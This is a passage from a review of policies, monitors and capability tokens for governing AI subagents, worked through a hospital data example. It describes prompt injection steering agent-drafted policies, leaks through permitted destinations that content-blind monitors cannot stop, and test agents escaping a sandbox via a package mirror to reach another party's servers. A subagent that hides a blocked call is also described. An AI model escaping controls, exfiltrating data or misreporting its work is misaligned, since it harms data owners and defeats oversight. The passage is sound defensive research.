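| DelegateGuard | None | Prototype, tested |
| AgentCap | None | Implementation, tested |
| Mandato | None, though a human may have to confirm a call | Under construction |
| AgenticRei | Duties with deadlines | Prototype |
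| Lee and Lee's ceiling | Subagents inherit duties and cannot remove them | Design only |
| Arora and colleagues' format | Rules on retention, deletion and logging, for developers to implement | Worked examples |

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, by Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), introduces AgenticRei. They point out that Rego and Cedar, two policy languages in wide commercial use, have no construct for a duty. In their example, an agent may install software on a company's machine but must then notify the head of information security. The engine permits the installation and adds the text of the duty to the result the agent reads. A separate component records the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.

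The alarm improves on an instruction in a prompt because it reveals when a duty has been missed. The agent still has to perform the duty, which in the example falls on the agent that acts. If that agent had handed the installation to a subagent, the policy would need another rule specifying which of them must send the notice.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, start from contract law, where delegation means transferring duties to someone else, and a third party is entitled to have those duties performed. In the patient example, that third party would be the patient. But their example contract terms, such as "expires in 10 seconds", limit what the agent may do.

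### Who sets the terms

In a pure capability system, the holder decides how far to narrow the permissions it passes on. This is sensible when only the holder knows how it will divide the work, but less so when the holder is a language model that has just read untrusted text, or when the data belongs to someone else.

Someone also has to write the first grant in the chain. In AgentCap the deployer writes the policy, and in Mandato the principal signs the mandate. DelegateGuard relies on a "trusted adapter", which uses templates to turn the user's request into a first grant. Everything further down the chain depends on that grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside destination to it, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because the monitor correctly enforced a bad policy.

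Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting which permissions an agent may hand on. An agent may be able to query a database but not to judge which other agents should have access to it. In that case, an outside verifier could approve the transfer.

None of this gives the hospital a voice. It is neither the user nor the deployer of the research team's agent. Lee and Lee therefore propose that the owner of the data declare a ceiling in the agreement, beneath which the holder may narrow as it likes. Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document whose fields fall into three classes: public facts such as the product code, commercial quantities, and the names of the companies involved. The customs agent of the company that receives it may read the facts and the quantities. The ceiling for its subagents is lower:

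| Part | Ceiling for any subagent |
|---|---|
| Fields | Public facts only |
| Purpose | Customs clearance |
| Depth | One level below the customs agent |
| Duties | The same as the customs agent's |

A subagent that checks the product code gets its data, but one that checks whether the buyer is a credit risk is refused because it needs the buyer's name. The hospital could similarly let a research agent read individual records but let its subagents see only counts.

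The owner can limit what any subagent may see without knowing which subagents the recipient will create. ODRL currently has no term for such a limit. Its terms for passing data on apply to data that moves, but a subagent may work on the data where it is.

In the proposed system, a subagent carries no rights. It presents a chain of signatures that leads back to a key issued by the recipient's connector. The decision point counts the signatures to find the subagent's depth, then looks up what the agreement allows at that depth. This keeps the terms in one place, but every action has to wait for a decision, and the owner cannot cut off one subagent without amending the agreement.

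The ceiling limits what a subagent can obtain from the decision point, but the agent above it can still paste a record it lawfully holds into the subagent's instructions. Lee and Lee acknowledge this and claim only that the ceiling provides least privilege and a better audit trail. They have not evaluated the ceiling, and nobody knows how often a reasonable ceiling would block a reasonable way of dividing the work.

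### Agents that write their own rules

Agents already draft policies. Some translate instructions into ODRL. In Progent, a defence that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compare with AgentCap, the same model that drives the agent also generates the policy for its task. Lee and Lee use the term "authorship hazard" for the danger that arises when an agent helps write the rules that bind agents like itself. The agent need not have any plan of its own for this to go wrong. Suppose a hospital's agent prepares a database for sharing and drafts the policy that goes with it. A recipient who can plant an instruction in a column name could steer the draft of the policy that will govern the recipient's own agents.

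One proposed remedy is to let agents draft but never publish. A human approves each draft, and the approval is valid once, for that exact text. This prevents an agent from publishing on its own, but a tired reviewer may approve whatever it submits, so the system also has to flag the changes that need careful review.

To find out which changes a filter would miss, Lee and Lee made 90 separate edits to the customs agreement. They had a program decide 344,512 possible requests before and after each one. Of the 90 edits, 75 changed which requests the policy allowed or weakened a duty. They then tested filters that compared the old policy with the new one and flagged apparent relaxations:

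| Kind of edit | Edits with an effect | Missed by a narrow reading of the filter's rules | Missed by a broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the policy's text | 69 | 33 | 0 |
| Changes only to a field's class | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the narrow reading, for instance, the filter flagged the deletion of a prohibition but not a change that made the prohibition apply to fewer people. Under the broad reading, it flagged both, but it also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect.

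The edits in the second row moved a field, such as the buyer's name, into a less sensitive class without changing the policy's wording. Moving a name into the public class allowed 80 requests that the policy had previously refused, 16 of them for a subagent. The duty to anonymise names also stopped applying to that name. The same thing could happen at a hospital if an agent relabelled a patient's postcode as "general information". The policy would still include the rule "remove identifying details", but the rule would no longer cover the postcode.

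A filter that reads only the policy must miss such edits, so the design of the test guaranteed the six misses. The experiment also measures how much one relabelling can change. When Lee and Lee also sent every change of class to a human, the filter flagged all six edits.

They constructed the edits to be harmful, so the figures do not measure how often real drafts contain them. The program was their own model of the rules, not a working connector. They did not test whether a reviewer would notice what was wrong with a flagged edit, and a reclassification can look like a corrected typing error. Reviewing would also take a lot of work. In their simulations, a central office needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how many drafts each submitted.

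The same hazard arises within a single task, because an agent that creates a subagent also writes the subagent's grant. Subset rules make this fairly safe, since a monitor can verify that the subagent's grant is narrower than the agent's own. They offer no protection if the agent is also allowed to relabel the data.

### How settled the proposals are

Attenuation is the most settled part. Macaroons, DelegateGuard, AgentCap and Mandato all use some form of it, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend tokens based on macaroons for delegation between agents. Common protocols do not yet support much of this. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives a caller either full use of a tool or none. The Agent2Agent protocol, which passes task objects between agents, accepts a task as finished when the subagent marks it finished. Tomašev and colleagues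 sketch extra fields for the task object that would specify what evidence of completion the subagent must supply, and they describe their examples as illustrations.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found two main gaps, in enforcement at the moment an agent uses a tool and in limits on the combined effect of individually permitted actions, such as those of the five subagents with ten queries each. They also argue that a decision needs a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the information behind a request came from. A chain of grants supplies only the record of authority. It would show that the formatting subagent may write to the team's leader, but not that a sentence in a patient's notes prompted the message.

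Most of these designs also assume that one party is at the top of the chain. For the patient's record, at least the hospital, the institute and the research team could claim that position, and their policies may conflict. Racioppi states that Mandato covers only the case of a single authority. AgenticRei can rank conflicting rules, but the three organisations would first have to agree on the ranking.

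## Would a policy on the task bind a subagent?

Suppose the hospital, the institute and the research team do agree on one policy, and the team's agent puts it in the task object for its tabulating subagent. Whether the policy binds the subagent depends on whether it reaches the subagent intact, whether the subagent can apply it, and whether anything stops a subagent that ignores it. Experiments from 2026 bear on all three, though many used small models or artificial tasks.

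### What a handoff loses

Agents usually delegate tasks in prose. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the interface between a lead agent and a subagent as a natural-language prompt with no typed contract, and notes that the subagent returns only its result. Unless another program attaches the policy, the subagent gets whatever version of it the lead agent writes.

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how much goes missing. Their agents carried out the checks that banks make on customers, such as looking for names on a sanctions list. The same cases went to a single agent, to a pipeline of three agents, and to a coordinator with subagents. In the two divided arrangements, an agent saw only what its colleagues wrote to it, not their tool results. Li and Wang counted how often a fact that one agent had discovered disappeared when it had to cross two handoffs to reach the agent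 that should act on it:

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros were inevitable, since a single agent hands nothing over. The weaker model's losses are too frequent to be due to chance, but each percentage for the stronger model reflects a single lost fact. The counts are small because the agents seldom found the relevant facts. Of the 596 episodes in the main comparison (the full study had 626), only 8, or 1.3%, ended with the task done, no serious breach of policy and the right decision about escalating the case. Li and Wang tested no frontier models, so we can't infer from their figures how often the leading models of late 2026 lose such facts.

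The agents had the full text of the bank's policy in their prompts, but they lost facts they needed to apply it correctly. In one task, a subagent discovered a company's hidden owner, but the coordinator never learned of it and nobody checked the owner. In another, a customer shared a name with a politically exposed person but had a different birth date and nationality. The report left out the mismatch, and the coordinator escalated the innocent customer's case.

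The patient's withdrawal of consent could also go unreported. A subagent tabulating reactions may read in a nurse's note that the patient telephoned to withdraw from the study. If it reports only the number of reactions, the recipient can have the rule "use only with consent" word for word and still not know that the patient has withdrawn.

Handoffs also weaken the rules. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens when a handoff rewords a restriction that should block an action. In its examples, a missing authorisation becomes an optional check, and an expired exception becomes a precedent for carrying on. Summarising over several handoffs deactivated 97.2% of the restrictions, and agents then took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Another rewording, "ownership deferral", deactivated fewer restrictions (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). When the agents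 received the original state directly, every restriction stayed active and no agent took a forbidden action.

Copying everything to the subagent avoids bad summaries but brings outdated material along. In Anthropic's Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits the whole conversation. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models a task they could solve from the evidence provided, plus notes from a parent agent that included a conclusion the parent had since replaced. With 32 copies of the outdated conclusion, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 19 percentage points lower than with no notes. Models with 4 billion or more parameters coped well as long as they also had the current note. Without that note, the four models tested followed the outdated conclusion in 69%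 to 97% of cases, even though the evidence still contained the right answer. A subagent that inherits a record of consent may well trust it even after the consent has been withdrawn.

Keeping the policy itself out of the prose protects it. DelegateGuard keeps its grants in a table that no agent can shorten or reword. A hospital could store consent the same way. But somebody has to enter the nurse's note about the telephone call in that table, and if only a subagent reads the note, the fact could still be lost in a handoff.

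### Rules that the subagent cannot apply

A subagent may receive a rule intact but lack the information to apply it. If the formatting subagent sees only a table of counts, it cannot tell whether every patient behind the counts has consented. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, forbids the system from silently dropping a restriction that a subagent cannot evaluate. The system must evaluate the restriction at the level closest to the action where the necessary information is available, and escalate the matter if no level can do so in time. In this example, the tabulating subagent or the database would check consent before the counts reach the formatter.

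A model can also understand a rule and still break it. Lee and Lee gave models trade documents containing protected company names, told them not to disclose the names, and then tried to extract them. A protected name appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 attempts. In 27 of those, the model had evidently recognised that the rule applied, because it refused the request, but it quoted the protected name in its refusal.

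### A duty in the prompt and a duty at the gateway

Lee and Lee also compared two ways to hide those names. In one condition, a sentence in the prompt stated the duty to hide them. In the other, a tool gateway removed the protected fields from each document before the model received it.

The first test ran without a model on 105 documents, each with at least one protected value in a named field. When the duty was only in the prompt, the data to be sent to the model contained a protected value in all 105 cases, compared with none when the gateway was used. The result without the gateway was guaranteed, because a sentence in a prompt does not change what a database returns. The gateway result was a modest test of whether the software could translate the contract's duty correctly and remove the right fields without damaging the others. The removal added about 19 microseconds per document.

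The gateway did no better than the prompt on harder documents. Lee and Lee prepared 16 in which the protected value sat in free text or an attached scan, could be deduced from permitted fields, or appeared only in part. Their scoring program could detect exposure in seven of these, and the gateway let the value through in all seven. Medical records contain a lot of free text, and a gateway that deletes the patient's name from its field will still miss the name in a note such as "Mrs Novak's daughter rang about the rash".

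Lee and Lee then connected nine model set-ups, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and counted 1,317 calls:

| | Duty in the prompt | Duty at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Protected value reached the model, ordinary requests | 220 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
| Protected value reached the model, attacks | 219 of 219 | 0 of 219 |
| Model disclosed it in its answer, ordinary requests | 5 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
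| Model disclosed it in its answer, attacks | 56 of 219 | 0 of 219 |
| Ordinary requests completed | 219 of 220 | 219 of 220 |

One open model with 8 billion parameters produced 47 of the 56 disclosures under attack, and three of the nine set-ups disclosed nothing. A good model with a clear prompt can therefore avoid disclosing the secret in most of these tests. That is enough if the patient's term is "do not publish my name", but not if it is "no subagent may receive my name", because putting the name in a subagent's prompt already breaks that rule.

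The gap also appears in rules about which tools an agent may use. Lee and Lee cite a test in which agents with the rule only in their prompt made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered the rate to between 4% and 37%, and a filter that hid the other tools lowered it to zero.

### Leaks through a permitted destination

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested whether DelegateGuard's grants still work over a longer exchange, in which agents converse, read text containing an attacker's instructions, and may try again after a refusal. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran 45 attacked tasks and 45 ordinary ones, and proposed 102 unsafe actions. Without DelegateGuard's monitor, 38 of the 45 attacked tasks leaked data. With it, 9 did, and all the ordinary tasks still finished. Once, the model retried a forbidden transmission right after the monitor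 refused it, and the monitor refused it again.

Much of that improvement follows from the design, since any working monitor blocks a destination missing from the grant. The improvement also depends on which destinations the grant allows. In another test, the grant included a convenient outside address, and 30 of 45 attacks got through because the monitor no longer protected against data theft or widening of authority. The other 15 attacks, which tried to act after somebody had cancelled the task, still failed.

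The nine remaining leaks are more interesting. All came from a code-review task whose one permitted destination was a public comment, so an agent that had read about an unpublished security flaw could post the details there. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such leaks. Let the monitor's decision depend on the holder h, purpose p, operation o, labels L, destination s and the chain of grants, but not on the content x. Then for any two messages x and x′:

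decide(h, p, o, L, s, x) = decide(h, p, o, L, s, x′)

Suppose x is a harmless comment that the monitor must allow for the task to succeed. The monitor then also allows x′, which contains the secret, and anyone who can read the destination can read the secret. The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the monitor ignores content. Labels help only if a trusted component assigns them, but in these attacks the agent declared the labels itself and could leave off the confidential one.

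Inspecting content closes the gap. A monitor that blocked every message containing the secret text stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked legitimate messages, and only 20% of ordinary tasks were completed. A model that judges each message in context would do better than this crude monitor, though it might misjudge some messages. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check, with grants to decide who may send what where and a content check for destinations that outsiders can read. For the research team, this means that a subagent writing to the team's leader needs less supervision than one adding tables to a public website.

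### Who runs the monitor

These results fit an argument that usage control has supported since before AI agents existed:

1. A rule constrains an action only if the action has to pass through a component that can refuse it.
2. The component is reliable only if the party it constrains cannot alter or bypass it.
3. Whoever runs a machine can usually alter the software on it.
4. A delegator's rule therefore binds a subagent where the delegator's side runs the component, and elsewhere depends on whoever does.

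The third step is the one to dispute, and trusted hardware is the best reason to dispute it. Where that hardware is sound, the delegator in effect runs a component on someone else's machine. Otherwise the answer depends on where the subagent runs:

| Where the subagent runs | What the research team can block | What the team must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| In the team's own runtime | Tool calls, messages and new subagents, if all of them pass through the gateway | The content of permitted messages |
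| At another company | The first transfer, and later requests to the team's database | Everything the company does with its copy |
| Behind an intermediary | The transfer to the intermediary, and later requests to the team's database | The same, plus whether the terms were passed on and to whom |

An operator can control large numbers of subagents in its own runtime, the software that starts the agents and connects them to tools. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked with a shared database under several layers of safety controls. But operators have to add much of this control themselves. The instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, let subagents inherit the parent's task tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides this.

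Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined the defaults of four widely used products. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegated authority, and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol had partial limits. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software to fill this gap, but they did run an attack scenario on LangGraph and inspect the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also simulated a hijacked subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The subagent could perform all of them with a shared password-like credential, but an average of only 1.5 with a narrowed token. Both numbers follow from the simulation's setup, though they illustrate well how much an unrestricted credential exposes.

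If the subagent runs at another company, the research team doesn't control the system that handles its data, just as a film studio doesn't control a viewer's player. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that outside agent services may supply logs without letting a customer intercept actions. The customer can then detect a breach, if the logs are accurate, but cannot prevent it. The team does better to keep the records in its own database and let the subagent send queries, any of which the team can refuse.

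An intermediary makes the policy harder to enforce. Suppose the team's agent hires an analysis firm's agent, which hires a charting company's agent. Only the first request passes through the team's gateway. A narrowed token still limits the charting agent's access to the team's database, because the database checks the token. But it doesn't protect records that the analysis firm's agent has already fetched and pasted into its instructions to the charting agent.

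The patient benefits less than the research team does, because even at best the team binds its subagents to its own version of her terms. From the hospital's side, the whole runtime, including the gateway, belongs to a recipient of her data.

### Where agents differ from film buyers

The comparison with copy protection is too pessimistic in two respects. Someone watching a film can record the screen with a camera, but a subagent can act only through the tools, messages and network connections that its runtime provides, and an operator can in principle put a check on each one. A subagent also usually gains nothing by breaking the rules, although an attacker's text or a badly chosen goal can push it to do so.

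In practice, operators overlook outlets. Lee and Lee recount a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents without its usual safeguards, in an environment that denied them direct internet access but let them install software packages from a mirror server. The agents used the mirror to exchange messages and credentials, then exploited unknown flaws in the mirror and in another party's systems to reach that party's production servers. According to the incident report, the production set-up and system prompt can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer, so instructions are useful even though they don't block anything.

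An agent that can write and run programs is especially hard to confine, because its program may contact a server directly instead of using the monitored email tool. If the team rents its model from an AI company, every record the subagent reads also goes to that company's servers, and rules about the subagent's tools don't cover this.

Unlike a film player, which outputs the same film it received, an agent paraphrases, so a filter that looks for exact names or fields may miss a description of the same patient. A parent agent can also pass on what it knows to its subagents, which is the gap in Lee and Lee's ceiling on them. They suggest checking the parent's outgoing messages against that ceiling, which would again require a judgement about content.

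### Policies over sequences of actions

Agents can also combine permitted steps into a forbidden result. An agent is allowed to read the patient's record and to email a colleague at another institute, but if it reads the record first, the email may include her diagnosis. A monitor that judges each action separately allows both. Stateful policies address this by taking earlier actions into account.

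Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, built such a system at Google. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data, and writes a policy that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls. For the tabulating job it might be:

```
read_records@r . send_email(to="team leader", body=PREDICATE(only_counts))
```

The dot means "followed by", and @r stores the database's reply so that later checks can use it. The agent must read the records before it sends anything. It may then send one email, only to the leader, and the body must pass a test called only_counts, which can compare it with the stored records. The engine tracks which steps the agent has completed and refuses any call that the policy doesn't allow next.

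Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This test is stricter than checking whether an attack tricks a model. Because a model had to write each policy, the design did not guarantee the result. On AgentDojo's short tasks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for simple lists of permitted tools. On the longer tasks in another benchmark, Toolathlon, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice as many as the lists did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as without a policy, but the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

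More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on either benchmark depended on meaning, usually the wording of a file or message that the policy allowed. Checking grants alone cannot stop these leaks, and checking sequences reduces the opportunity for them but does not eliminate it. The policies also come from the user's request, so they give Sapien no basis for blocking something the user asks for but the patient has forbidden.

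Kaptein and colleagues propose rules for all the agents in an organisation. Each policy j is a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, Pᵢ its actions so far, s* the action it proposes, and Σ a record shared across agents, for instance of who has read what. The result is the estimated probability that s* breaks the policy. A rule against leaks might divide the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read by the maximum on the scale, so that an outside email scores 0.8 after the agent has read a record of sensitivity 4 out of 5. The system combines the scores of all policies:

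v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This formula treats the policies as independent, so ten policies that each assign a 10% risk yield a combined risk of 65%, even if the same harmless feature of an email triggers all ten. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that adding policies can block actions no single policy would block, and that nobody has calibrated the scores against real violations. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

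If several subagents share a quota, the shared record Σ could hold their combined total. However, the implementation Kaptein and colleagues describe updates its shared record after a short delay, so agents acting at the same moment may together exceed the quota.

It is unresolved which parts of a subagent's history should pass back to its parent. Suppose the tabulating subagent reads the patient's record and replies, "One case in the over-80 group needed intensive care." The parent's own history shows no access to patient records, so the monitor lets it email the sentence to an outsider. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers the subagent triggered. The parent then inherits the restrictions of every subagent it has used, and after a few dozen delegations it may be unable to email anyone. They leave open whether a subagent's violations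 should count against its parent and how organisations would share these histories. An outside company may refuse to reveal what its agents read.

### Stopping when told

Duties are harder to impose on a subagent than limits, for the same reasons as with any recipient. Stopping when told is the most important duty, and it is also the easiest to turn into a limit. An operator can end a process in its own runtime whether or not the subagent cooperates. For subagents waiting in a queue or running on several machines, it can use cascading revocation, in which revoking one grant also ends every grant below it, so nobody needs to know how many subagents exist. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with five workers that tried to send otherwise legitimate results after the task was cancelled. DelegateGuard refused all five, while a fixed list of permitted destinations allowed them all.

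This works only if the monitor looks up the grants for each request. In Lee and Lee's tests, software that reused a decision for 30 seconds allowed another 591 requests after the agreement had ended. An outside company can also ignore an order to stop. The team can cut off the company's access to the database, or give it short-lived credentials that lapse unless renewed, but the company's subagent can keep using any data it has already fetched.

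Revocation can conflict with other duties. If a subagent needs a grant to delete files, revoking its grants also prevents it from deleting its working copies of the patient's record. A subagent stopped halfway through updating a table may leave the table inconsistent. The operator's runtime should therefore clean up, and it should locate the copies before stopping a subagent.

### Reporting back

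A monitor can't make a subagent do its work. Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien provides safety but not liveness, so an attacker who persuades an agent to give up breaks no rule that Sapien enforces. The practical response is to give mechanical duties to ordinary software. In Lee and Lee's tests, a gateway wrote the required record of a document's origin before releasing the document in 10 of 10 cases. When nothing was assigned to the job, no records were written. A runtime can also delete files and send the patient a standard notice.

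Only part of reporting can be automated. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that told its subagent to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site's rules for automated visitors blocked the page, but the subagent did not report this, and the lead agent kept sending requests that were blocked for the same reason. A gateway could have reported the failed call. Li and Wang's test environment likewise logs each tool call and the name of the agent that made it, instead of relying on the agents' accounts.

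A log of tool calls would not show that a nurse's note mentioned a withdrawal of consent. For facts like this, Li and Wang suggest structured handoffs that specify what a report must contain. The tabulating subagent would have to fill in a field for withdrawals of consent, and software could reject a report that left the field empty. The software could not verify an answer of "none". The team could estimate how often that answer is false by adding fictitious patients whose notes contain a withdrawal and checking whether the subagent reports them.
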